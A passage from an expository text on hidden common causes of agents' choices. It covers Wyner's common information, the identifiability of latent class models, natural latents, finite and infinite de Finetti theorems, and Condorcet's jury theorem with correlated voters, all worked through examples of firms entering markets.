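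C(A; B) = min I(A, B; S), over all states S with A ⊥ B | S.

Here I(A, B; S) is the mutual information between the pair of choices and the state. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) notes that explicit formulas exist for only a few kinds of distribution. One of them covers pairs of binary choices in which each option has probability 1/2, as in the two-firm table. The calculation has three steps:

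1. Take the probability that the choices differ, p = 0.18.
2. Compute a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2 = (1 − √0.64)/2 = 0.1.
3. The common information is 1 + h(p) − 2h(a) = 1 + 0.680 − 2 × 0.469 = 0.742 bits.

The first two terms in step 3 add up to 1.68 bits, the uncertainty about the pair of choices before anyone learns the state. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known, 0.469 bits for each firm. Here a is the probability that a firm departs from the choice the state favours, and it equals 0.1 in the demand model. Demand is therefore a least informative state for this table. A state that records A's choice carries 1 bit about the pair, and one that records both choices carries all 1.68 bits.

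The common information exceeds the mutual information because demand is a better guide to each firm than the other firm is. Knowing B's choice, one can predict A's correctly 82% of the time, and knowing demand, 90% of the time. For any state that screens off the choices,

I(A, B; S) = I(A; B) + I(A; S | B) + I(B; S | A).

The last two terms measure how much the state tells us about each firm's choice beyond what the other firm's choice already does. With demand as the state, the sum is 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.74 bits. For a state to carry only 0.32 bits, both terms would have to be zero, and no such state exists for this table.

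Wyner also showed that the quantity measures how much shared randomness is needed to reproduce a joint pattern. Suppose a franchisor wants two branches that cannot communicate to reproduce the two-firm pattern over a long series of markets. The franchisor sends both branches the same random bits, and each branch adds its own coin tosses. The branches need about 0.74 shared bits per market to come as close as they like to the target distribution. An exact match requires about 0.79, according to a formula given by Yu and Tan.

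The formula for normally distributed variables applies to the advertising budgets that had a correlation of 0.64. Their mutual information is 0.38 bits and their common information is 1.09 bits. The state that achieves this minimum has a correlation of 0.8 with each budget, so it is the same state that Suppes and Zanotti's construction gave.

A least informative state can still be impossible to recover from the choices. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) makes this point for symmetric binary pairs. When the two firms make different choices, high and low demand are equally likely, so even a complete record of their choices leaves the state uncertain.

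### Two models of the same two firms

The analyst's marks from earlier are an alternative to demand as the hidden state. They covered 16/41 of the markets, or about 39%, and both firms were certain to enter each marked market. Suppose now that the marks represent something real, a government subsidy, and that each firm still enters the unmarked markets with probability 0.18.

Each firm then enters with probability 16/41 + (25/41)(0.18) = 0.5, and both enter with probability 16/41 + (25/41)(0.18²) = 0.41. These two numbers determine the rest of the table, so the subsidy model and the demand model give the same probability for every combination of the two firms' decisions. But if a ministry put every market into the favourable state, each firm would enter 90% of markets under the demand model and all of them under the subsidy model.

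Infinitely many other models fit the table. Even if both firms follow the same rule, the favourable state can have any probability q from 16/41 to 25/41. Each firm then enters with probability 0.5 + 0.4√((1 − q)/q) in that state and 0.5 − 0.4√(q/(1 − q)) in the other state. A model with a two-valued state and a separate rule for each firm has five unknowns: the probability of the favourable state and two entry probabilities per firm. But the table gives only three independent numbers, because its four entries add up to 1.

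A state's simplicity is not evidence that the firms responded to it, and different measures of simplicity favour different states here. Both models use two values. Wyner's criterion prefers the state that carries less information about the choices, so it favours demand, at 0.74 bits against 0.85 for the subsidy. Choosing the state with the shortest average description favours the subsidy, whose entropy is slightly lower, at 0.96 bits against 1 for demand.

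A third firm that follows the same rule as the first two provides such evidence.

| | Demand model | Subsidy model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favourable state | 0.5 | 0.390 |
| Entry probability in that state | 0.9 | 1 |
| Entry probability otherwise | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Two given firms both enter | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| All three firms enter | 0.365 | 0.394 |
| None of the three enters | 0.365 | 0.336 |

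If the state has two values, these numbers are enough to recover it. The two entry probabilities are the roots of a quadratic equation z² = cz + d. The average of z over the state is the probability that a given firm enters, 0.5, and the average of z² is the probability that two given firms both enter, 0.41. Averaging both sides therefore gives 0.41 = 0.5c + d. Multiplying by z before averaging brings in the probability that all three firms enter. If that probability is 0.365, the result is 0.365 = 0.41c + 0.5d. Solving the two equations gives c = 1 and d = −0.09, so the roots are 0.9 and 0.1. If the probability is 0.3938 instead, the roots are 1 and 0.18.

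Sampling error makes the models harder to separate in real data. If the analyst compares only how often all three firms enter, the difference of 0.029 equals two standard errors in a sample of about 1,100 markets.

### When more agents fix the state

Statisticians call a model with a finite number of hidden states and conditionally independent observations a latent class model. Its parameters are the probability of each state and each agent's choice probabilities in each state. These parameters are identifiable if no other set of parameters produces the same joint distribution.

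Joseph Kruskal proved the central theorem in 1977, for three agents and a state with r values. For each agent, write a table with one row per value of the state, listing the agent's choice probabilities in that row. The agent's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every value of the state has positive probability, the three agents' joint distribution fixes all the parameters, apart from the order of the states, whenever

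k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

In the demand model, each firm has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are linearly independent, so its Kruskal rank is 2. The three ranks sum to 6, the minimum required for a two-valued state. The firms can follow different rules, as long as each responds to demand. If the third firm ignores demand, its two rows are identical and its rank is 1. The sum then falls to 5, and the analyst faces the two-firm problem again.

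*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) extends the theorem to larger numbers of agents by sorting them into three groups and treating each group's combined choices as a single choice with many options. If each agent has two options, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 agents are enough for r states, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three agents are enough for two states, five for three or four states, and seven for five to eight. Fewer agents are needed when each has more options. For example, three agents with three options each can identify a three-valued state.

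Having fewer parameters than independent numbers in the joint distribution does not guarantee that the parameters can be recovered. Leo Goodman studied a model of four binary choices with a three-valued state. The model has 14 parameters and the joint distribution has 15 independent numbers, but the distributions the model can produce form only a 13-dimensional set, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit each typical distribution in that set.

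The result for larger groups is generic, meaning it can fail only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Allman and colleagues conclude that analysts are unlikely to encounter these exceptions, which is reasonable if the parameters come from a continuous distribution. But some of the exceptions are hypotheses that people care about, such as the possibility that the third firm ignores demand.

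The state is also hard to identify from data in cases close to an exception. Suppose the third firm enters with probability 0.52 when demand is high and 0.48 when it is low. Kruskal's condition holds, so exact probabilities would identify the state. But an adjusted subsidy model reproduces the table for every pair of firms and changes the probability that all three enter by only 0.0014. By the same comparison, separating the models by two standard errors would take more than 300,000 markets.

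Even when the theorem applies, the order of the states is arbitrary, so the data can identify a state in which firms enter 90% of the time but not what that state represents, such as high demand or cheap credit. And if the firms respond in the same way to two conditions, the data determine only the sum of their probabilities.

The theorem also takes the number of states as given, so uniqueness holds only among models with that number. Allman and colleagues set aside the problem of finding the right number. The state that records all three firms' choices has eight values and fits any three-firm table, including the one that demand produces.

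Many models use a continuous state, such as a person's ability or the strength of demand, without assuming a shape for its distribution. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, showed that exact identifiability then fails almost everywhere, because arbitrarily close but distinct models give the same distribution of observations. By contrast, an infinite sequence of exchangeable choices completely determines the distribution of the agents' shared choice probability.

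The failure of identification matters less as the number of observed variables, n, grows. The range of parameters that fit equally well shrinks at the rate exp(−c(log n)²) for some constant c, which is faster than any power of 1/n. Cui and Xu conclude that consistent estimates and valid inference remain possible. Because their result depends on n being large, it is reassuring for a survey with hundreds of questions but not for an analyst with three firms.

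### States that two modellers can translate

Two analysts may agree about every probability in a table and still use different hidden states, as the demand and subsidy models show. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one analyst can be sure of translating between their hidden states. They had in mind communication between agents with different internal concepts, such as people from different cultures or humans and AI systems.

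Two modellers, Alice and Bob, assign the same joint distribution to two observations, and each has a state that screens off one observation from the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's state is guaranteed to be a function of any screening state Bob could choose exactly when her state is redundant, meaning that either observation alone is enough to determine it. They call a screening state that is also redundant a natural latent.

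In the exact case, redundancy is sufficient for Bob's state to determine Alice's. Suppose Alice can compute her state from either the first observation or the second, and both computations always give the same result. Given Bob's state, the two observations are independent, so the two results are too. Independent results that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's state has only one possible value once Bob's is known.

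Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could choose either observation as his state, because the two observations are trivially independent given either one. If Alice's state must be a function of whatever state Bob chooses, it must be a function of each observation alone.

Suppose two firms always open in the same region but choose their store sizes independently. The region is then a natural latent, because either firm's choice reveals it and the two choices are independent given the region. Any state that makes the choices conditionally independent must determine the region.

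The original two firms have no natural latent. All four combinations of their choices occur, so the only variable that one can compute with certainty from either choice is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the choices correlated. In 1973, Gács and Körner introduced a measure of this shared information, the largest entropy of any variable that one can compute from either observation alone. It is zero for the two firms, while Wyner's measure is 0.74 bits. The two measures are equal only when a variable that one can compute from either observation explains all of the dependence between them, as the region does.

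Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. Let ε₁ be how far, in bits, the observations are from being independent given Bob's state. Let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about Alice's state that remains after seeing either observation. Then the uncertainty about Alice's state given Bob's is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

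For the two firms, the bound is almost useless. A single choice leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about demand, so the bound is 0.94 bits, while demand has only 1 bit of entropy. The bound improves quickly if each firm makes several decisions under the same demand. Suppose each firm decides separately about five towns in a region, with the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One firm's five decisions leave about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about demand, so any other state that screens off the two firms' sets of decisions must determine demand to within about 0.09 bits.

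Grouping matters because the error bound grows with the number of observations. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, since each batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias while a single roll gives little information about it.

A weaker version of redundancy requires only that the state add no information about either observation once the other is known. In the equation for common information, this makes the last two terms zero. A state that combines the region with an unrelated coin toss meets this condition, although nobody could infer the toss from the firms' choices. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, offered a proof that whenever a state approximately meets the weaker condition, another state approximately meets the stronger one. A step in that proof was invalid, and a new,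 computer-checked proof followed a year later. The new proof allows the error to grow by a large constant factor, so for now the guarantee is useful only when the original error is very small.

The translation theorem covers fewer cases than its motivation suggests. Alice and Bob must already agree on the probabilities and on how to divide the world into observations, and those observations must be at least approximately independent given Bob's state. Bob's state may also contain details that Alice's lacks, so translation in both directions requires both states to be natural latents. A natural latent need not be a cause. For example, the region where both firms opened is a natural latent, but it only restates part of what they chose.

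## Many interchangeable agents: de Finetti's theorem and its finite versions

With two or three firms, many hidden states fit the same choices, and the analyst has to pick one. The options are much narrower when the group is large and the analyst cannot tell its members apart. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that if such a group could grow without limit, its members' choices are distributed as if each agent entered independently with the same unknown probability. The joint distribution of the choices also determines how likely each value of that probability is. In a finite group the result generally holds only approximately, and for two agents it can fail completely.

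### When agents are interchangeable

Choices are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however we relabel the agents. When each agent either enters or stays out, the probability of a combination depends only on how many agents enter. The choices in the two-firm table are exchangeable because "only A enters" and "only B enters" both have probability 0.09.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and it means an observer can learn about one firm from the decisions of others. If firms are independent and each enters with a known probability of 0.5, an observer who sees a hundred entries learns nothing about the next firm. In the demand model, which is exchangeable, the probability that another firm enters rises from 0.5 to 0.82 after one entry and to 0.89 after two.

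Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the observer knows. It suits a list of similar firms whose names carry no information. It fails once the observer learns that one is a discount chain or that two are neighbours who talk. Every pair of firms must have the same joint distribution, and so must every trio, so equal marginal probabilities are not enough.

Random sampling guarantees exchangeability. If an analyst draws five firms at random from a register of 1,000 and numbers them in the order drawn, the firms' choices are exchangeable even if the firms on the register differ greatly, because any five firms are equally likely to be drawn in every order.

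Choices can be exchangeable even when some agents influence others. In an earlier example, firms A and B toss fair coins and firm C enters exactly when their choices match. The number of entrants is then always odd, and each of the four combinations with an odd number of entrants has probability 1/4. The choices are therefore exchangeable, although C watches the other two.

### De Finetti's theorem

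Suppose a sequence of agents could continue without end, each agent either enters or stays out, and the first n choices are exchangeable for every n. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that any given combination in which h of n agents enter has probability

P = ∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(θ).

The hidden state is θ. Given θ, each agent enters with probability θ, independently of the others. The integral is the mixture formula with every agent following the same rule and the state taking as many values as necessary. In the demand model, μ gives probability 1/2 to each of θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1.

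Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to choices among many options. The state is then a probability distribution over the options. For firms choosing among three regions, it is three probabilities that add up to 1. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the result for any compact Hausdorff space, which includes every finite list of options and every range of prices between two limits. Some such condition is necessary, because the theorem fails on an unusual space of options that Lester Dubins and David Freedman found.

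### Drawing from an urn

The proof rests on the difference between drawing balls from an urn and keeping them out, and drawing them and putting them back. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti’s Gambit*, sketches it in roughly these steps:

1. Take n agents from a longer sequence of N, and let R be the share of the N who enter.
2. Suppose R = r. By exchangeability, every arrangement of the rN entrants among the N agents is equally likely. The n choices therefore have the same distribution as n draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, rN of them white.
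3. Average over the possible values of r. This gives an exact formula for the n choices, with draws from an urn in place of independent choosers.
4. Let N grow. Removing a few balls from a very large urn hardly changes its contents, so the draws become independent, each white with probability r. The distribution of R approaches μ.

If exactly 5 of 10 interchangeable firms enter, the probability that two given firms both enter is 5/10 × 4/9 = 0.222. If exactly 500 of 1,000 enter, the probability is 0.2497. It would be 0.25 if the firms decided independently, each entering with probability 1/2.

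The last step also shows why μ is unique: the joint distribution determines the distribution of R for every N, and therefore its limit. The state θ is the limiting share of agents who enter, which is why the theorem matters for predicting the averages of large groups.

The probability that k given agents all enter is E[θᵏ]. The values of E[θ], E[θ²], E[θ³] and so on together determine a distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, which is another way to see the uniqueness. Two firms' decisions determine only the first two of these values, so separating the demand model from the subsidy model took a third firm.

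### Groups that cannot grow

Suppose a town issues one licence, firms A and B are equally likely to get it, and only the firm that gets it enters. The firms' choices are exchangeable, but no mixture of identical independent choosers produces them. In such a mixture, each firm would enter independently with probability θ, given a random θ shared by both. The probability that both enter is 0, so E[θ²] = 0 and θ must always be 0. The probability that both stay out is also 0, so E[(1 − θ)²] = 0 and θ must always be 1, which is a contradiction.

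The general reason is that, by the covariance rule, the covariance of two identical choosers equals the variance of θ, so it is never negative. But in the licence example, the two firms' choices have a correlation of −1.

The firms' decisions are easy to represent with a state to which the firms respond differently, such as the name of the firm that gets the licence. In line with Suppes and Zanotti's theorem, Leonetti (2016) notes in *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* that every joint distribution is an ordinary mixture of distributions in which the agents choose independently, provided the agents may differ. A finite group can therefore have a hidden state without a common response rule.

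The same problem can arise with more than two agents. Suppose five delivery vans always take five different routes, with every assignment equally likely. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2014) uses an example of this form. The vans never all take route 1, so in a mixture of identical choosers the probability of choosing route 1 would have to be zero in every state. The same is true of the other four routes, but the five probabilities must add up to 1.

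Larger groups can have only weaker negative correlations. If N exchangeable choices each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Since a variance cannot be negative, ρ ≥ −1/(N − 1). The two licence applicants have ρ = −1, the limit for N = 2, so no third firm could join them and keep the choices exchangeable. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, calculate that a correlation of −0.01 limits a group to 100 members. Their figure assumes that the number of entrants varies; if it is fixed, 101 members are possible. If a group can grow without limit while its choices stay exchangeable, their correlation cannot be negative.

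Three or more agents can avoid negative correlation and still not be a mixture of identical independent choosers. In the coin-tossing example, the choices of firms A, B and C are pairwise uncorrelated. If the firms were such a mixture, θ would have zero variance and the three choices would be independent, which they are not.

Leonetti gives conditions for deciding such cases. Let qⱼ be the probability that j particular firms enter and the rest stay out. Three exchangeable firms are an ordinary mixture exactly when q₁² ≤ q₀q₂ and q₂² ≤ q₁q₃. The demand model meets both conditions, with q₀ = q₃ = 0.365 and q₁ = q₂ = 0.045. The coin-tossing firms violate the first because q₁ = 1/4 while q₀ = q₂ = 0. For larger groups, the exact test uses two matrices built from the same probabilities.

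Most exchangeable distributions for a large group are not ordinary mixtures. If we pick the distribution of the number of entrants uniformly at random, the result is an ordinary mixture with probability 2/3 for two firms, 0.3 for three and about 0.09 for four. Leonetti cites G. R. Wood's calculation that this probability tends to zero as the group grows.

### How good the approximation is

The joint distribution of choices in a whole finite exchangeable group is seldom an exact mixture of identical independent choosers, but the distribution for a few agents from a large group is always close to one. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the gap in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If n choices among c options are exchangeable, the distribution of any k of them lies within a distance of 2ck/n from some such mixture. With any number of options, the distance is at most k(k − 1)/n.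 The proof compares draws from an urn with and without replacement. In the approximating mixture, θ is the share of the whole group that enters.

These bounds use variation distance, which authors define in two ways. *deFinetti's Theorem Part II*, a set of notes on the 1980 paper, defines it as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Bobkov (2005), in *Generalized Symmetric Polynomials and an Approximate De Finetti Representation*, omits the factor of 2, so the first bound becomes ck/n. The two conventions are easy to confuse. Gavalakis and colleagues, for example, define the distance with the factor but print the general bound as k(k − 1)/2n, which is half the correct value. All the distances below include the factor of 2.

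For five firms from an exchangeable group of 1,000, each with two options, the first bound is 2 × 2 × 5/1,000 = 0.02 and the second is 5 × 4/1,000 = 0.02. The mixture therefore gives the probability of any event, such as "at least four of the five enter", to within 0.01. This holds for the five firms drawn from the register, however the 1,000 firms made their decisions.

The general bound can't be improved much. Suppose 1,000 vans take 1,000 different routes. Any five vans take five different routes, but five draws with replacement repeat a route with probability 0.00997. The distance between the two distributions is twice this, 0.0199, and no other mixture of independent draws comes closer.

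When the number of options is small, a bound in relative entropy is sharper. The relative entropy of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when Q gives very little probability to something that is likely under P. Gavalakis and colleagues review a bound that they had proved earlier:

D ≤ (c − 1)k(k − 1) / [2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)].

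For the five firms, this is about 0.00001. Pinsker's inequality bounds the variation distance by √(2D), which is 0.0045 here, less than a quarter of the 1980 figure. The gap between the bounds widens for larger samples from the same 1,000 firms.

| Firms considered | 2ck/n | k(k − 1)/n | From relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0045 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 9.9 (no information) | 0.105 |

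The review also proves a bound that does not depend on the number of options, −log(1 − k(k − 1)/2n). This bound is nearly the best possible in relative entropy, but it implies only a weak bound on variation distance, 0.14 for the five firms. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (Ye, Bergh and Datta, 2026) proves that some mixture gives every event at least 1 − ck/n times its true probability. The error in earlier guarantees of this kind grew as k²/n.

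### Exact mixtures with negative weights

Kerns and Székely proved that the joint distribution of any finite exchangeable group is exactly a weighted sum of distributions of identical independent choosers, where the weights add up to 1 but can be negative. E. T. Jaynes had already proved this for two options. Claude Dellacherie and Paul-André Meyer had sketched the result for real-valued variables in a 1982 textbook, but they considered it inessential and said they would not use it.

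For the two firms competing for a licence, three values of θ are enough.

| θ | Weight | Both enter | Only A enters | Only B enters | Neither enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Counting the middle row twice gives the two firms the right chance of differing, but it also lets them match half the time. The negative weights subtract those matches.

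A negative weight is a correction in a sum and cannot be the probability of a state, so nobody could simulate the two firms by first drawing θ with these weights. Kerns and Székely describe the method as "merely a mathematical technique". They use it to show that Bayesian estimates can still converge on the true parameter when observations are negatively correlated. They also apply it to particles that cannot occupy the same energy state, much as the vans cannot share a route, but they decline to give the weights a physical meaning.

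A negative weight in one formula also does not rule out an ordinary mixture, because the weights are not unique. Janson and colleagues represent the same opposite pair with weights of −5/8 on θ = 0 and θ = 1, and 9/8 on θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3. We can conclude that the agents do not share a response rule only if every set of weights includes a negative one. In that case, the group also cannot belong to an unlimited exchangeable sequence.

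### Agents of several kinds

Often an observer can sort agents into kinds but cannot tell apart the members of each kind. Choices are partially exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when we relabel agents within a kind.

Suppose a market has two ordinary firms and two discount chains, and high and low demand are equally likely. The ordinary firms each enter with probability 0.9 under high demand and 0.1 under low demand, and the discounters do the reverse, so each firm enters half the time. But the probability that only the two ordinary firms enter is 0.328, while the probability that only a particular ordinary firm and a particular discounter enter is 0.008. The four choices are therefore not exchangeable, but they are partially exchangeable.

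De Finetti's theorem extends to this case if the number of agents of each kind could grow without limit. The state becomes a list with one entry probability for each kind, here (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). Only agents of different kinds can have negatively correlated decisions. In the example, the covariance is 0.16 within each kind and −0.16 between kinds.

For finite groups, Leonetti proved the corresponding formula with signed weights. He also derived a necessary condition for nonnegative weights: whatever we already know about the other agents' choices, learning that one firm entered must not make another firm of the same kind less likely to enter. The coin-tossing firms violate this condition. If A has stayed out, B enters with probability 1/2, but learning that C entered lowers that probability to 0.

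Dividing agents into more kinds makes the assumption that agents of the same kind are interchangeable easier to satisfy but less informative. If every agent is its own kind, any joint distribution satisfies it, and the theorem yields only a hidden state that specifies every agent's choice.

### A real propensity or a record of beliefs

De Finetti held that probabilities are degrees of belief, and he did not regard θ as a fact about the world. In his view, a person who judges some events exchangeable need not also assume an unknown chance behind them. In his 1974 preface, reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he described the theorem as a bridge between this approach and the older one. On his reading, θ and μ compactly record how the observer's predictions respond to evidence. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*,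 introduces economists to the parameters and priors of standard statistical models in the same way.

The rival reading treats θ as a real propensity that exists whether or not anyone has beliefs about it. Schwarz argues that this view has trouble explaining how we learn about chances. If a coin's chance of heads is a basic fact, any sequence of tosses is compatible with any chance strictly between 0 and 1, so it is unclear why a run of heads should be evidence of a high chance. On de Finetti's account, the usual rule for learning about θ follows from exchangeable beliefs about the tosses.

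Taken strictly, though, de Finetti's account implies that radium atoms have no half-life. Schwarz therefore develops a milder version in which people can have true or false beliefs about chances, and chances do not change when beliefs do. A problem remains when two scientists whose beliefs have different symmetries assign radium-227 half-lives of 42 seconds and 42 years. Schwarz suggests that some starting beliefs are objectively irrational. This handles the case, but it requires an objective standard for beliefs that de Finetti seems to have rejected.

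Real beliefs are also often not exchangeable. As Schwarz notes elsewhere, someone who sees heads and tails alternate will expect the alternation to continue, whereas exchangeable beliefs depend only on the number of each. A reasonable observer gives some probability to such patterns, so the theorem describes that observer's beliefs only after setting them aside.

The theorem does not settle the dispute. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) defends de Finetti's reading with the example of a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success, which it interprets as a summary of beliefs about patients. In the comments on the post, Herrmann agreed that the theorem "doesn't rule out chances" and shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning can do without them. Exchangeable beliefs are also compatible with real chances. *Algorithmic Randomness,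 Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (Barrett and Chen, 2025) combines such beliefs with laws that require the world's history to be random in a precise sense, and derives the principle that belief should match a known chance.

Whether chances exist is a separate question from whether the agents' shared state causes their choices. Someone who denies that chances exist can still believe that demand is real and that both firms respond to it. An observer can use θ to predict the next firm's choice without settling either question, but predicting the effect of a regulator's intervention requires knowing what produced the choices, which can't be inferred from exchangeability.

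Exchangeable choices can arise from copying, without a shared condition. Suppose the first firm enters with probability 1/2, and each later firm enters with probability (e + 1)/(m + 2), where e is the number of entrants among the m firms before it. Each later firm responds only to its predecessors, but the choices are still exchangeable. For example, "enter, then stay out" and "stay out, then enter" both have probability 1/2 × 1/3. By de Finetti's theorem, the choices are therefore also a mixture of independent choices with a shared probability of entry θ, here with all values of θ equally likely. If a regulator compels the first firm to enter, the second enters with probability 2/3 under the copying rule, but with probability 1/2 if the firms were instead responding to a condition that set θ in advance.

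## Predicting a group's choices and the accuracy of its majority

In de Finetti's theorem, the hidden state θ is the share of agents who enter in the long run, so predicting how many agents in a large group will enter means predicting θ. Adding agents averages out their individual variation but does not reduce the variation in θ. For the same reason, a jury whose members all rely on the same misleading evidence can reach the wrong verdict however large it is.

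### The share who enter

Suppose 100 firms follow the rule from the two-firm example, entering with probability 0.9 when demand is high and 0.1 when it is low. Given high demand, the firms decide independently, so by the law of large numbers the share that enters is close to 0.9. Its standard deviation is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, so it falls between 0.84 and 0.96 about 95% of the time. Under low demand, the share is close to 0.1. The average over both cases is 0.5, but a forecast of 50 entrants will almost always be wrong by about 40. If each firm had tossed its own fair coin, the number of entrants would be between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time.

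More generally, let aᵢ(s) be the probability that agent i enters in state s. If the agents choose independently given the state, then by the conditional law of large numbers, the gap between the share who enter and the average of the aᵢ(s) tends to zero with probability 1 in every state as the group grows. The share therefore approaches the same number in every state only if the average entry probability does.

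That can happen even when every agent responds to the state. In a group of 50 ordinary firms and 50 discount chains with the opposite rule, the expected share is 0.5 whatever demand is, because the opposed responses cancel. The share's standard deviation is 0.03, compared with 0.05 for 100 firms tossing coins, so this group is easier to forecast than an independent one.

Economists often replace a large population with a continuum of agents, one for each point of an interval, so that the law of large numbers holds exactly. This requires care because the average of a continuum of independent choices is usually not well defined in standard measure theory. Peter Hammond and Yeneng Sun studied such economies when a shock affects everyone, and found that the agents' remaining risks are independent given that shock. *Conditional Exact Law of Large Numbers and Asymmetric Information Economies* (Qiao,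 Sun and Zhang, 2014) extended the exact law, and its converse, to agents whose shocks are independent given a general macroeconomic state. With a continuum of firms like the original two, exactly 90% would enter under high demand and exactly 10% under low demand.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

The variance of the share has two parts, the variance of its expected value across states and the average variance within a state. For n firms with the original rule,

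Var(share) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/n = 0.16 + 0.09/n.

Only the second part shrinks as firms are added. With 100 firms, the variance is 0.1609. If m firms decide independently and each enters half the time, the share that enters has variance 0.25/m, which equals 0.1609 when m is about 1.55. By this measure, 100 firms that respond to the same demand are equivalent to about 1.55 independent firms.

The same comparison works for any group. If n choices each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of the share is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m gives the effective number of agents:

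m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is positive, the effective number approaches 1/r as the group grows. With r = 0.64 the limit is 1.5625, so the effective number for a million firms is barely higher than for a hundred. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits the effective number to ten. *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965), and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits the corresponding result for votes to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

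If the correlations differ between pairs, r is their average. In the mixed group of 50 ordinary firms and 50 discounters, the average is about −0.006, and the 100 firms are equivalent to about 278 independent ones.

The effective number applies to a forecast that someone makes before seeing demand or any firm's decision. Once the first few decisions are known, correlation makes the rest easier to forecast, because those few largely reveal demand.

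### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result on how often a majority vote picks the correct answer is the Marquis de Condorcet's, from 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters each choose correctly with the same probability p > 1/2, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of voters and tends to 1. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes converges to p, which is more than half.

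Independence is the assumption that usually fails. A secret ballot can stop voters from influencing one another, but it does not remove the common causes of their votes. *Jury Theorems* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) lists several such causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that affect everyone's judgement. If one voter is wrong, these causes are more likely to be misleading, so other voters are more likely to be wrong too.

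Suppose voters are right with probability 0.8 on ordinary questions, which make up 90% of all questions, and with probability 0.3 on misleading ones. Their votes are independent given the type of question. Each voter is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 overall. If each voter is right with probability p on a given type of question, at least two of three are right with probability 3p² − 2p³. We have to calculate this separately for each type and then take the average, weighted by each type's share of questions. The last column of the table shows the result of treating the votes as independent at 0.75.

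| Voters | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.897 | 0.966 |
| 19 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.902 | 0.991 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

As the group grows very large, its majority gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading question wrong, so its accuracy approaches 0.9, the share of questions that are ordinary. The error from assuming that voters are independent is small for three voters but grows with the group. With 19 voters, the independent calculation predicts a wrong majority on fewer than 1% of questions, while the true figure is almost 10%.

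*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule for voters who are independent and equally competent given a shared state. As the group grows, the probability of a wrong majority tends to the probability that the state pushes each voter's chance of being right below 1/2. (This leaves aside states in which the chance is exactly 1/2.)

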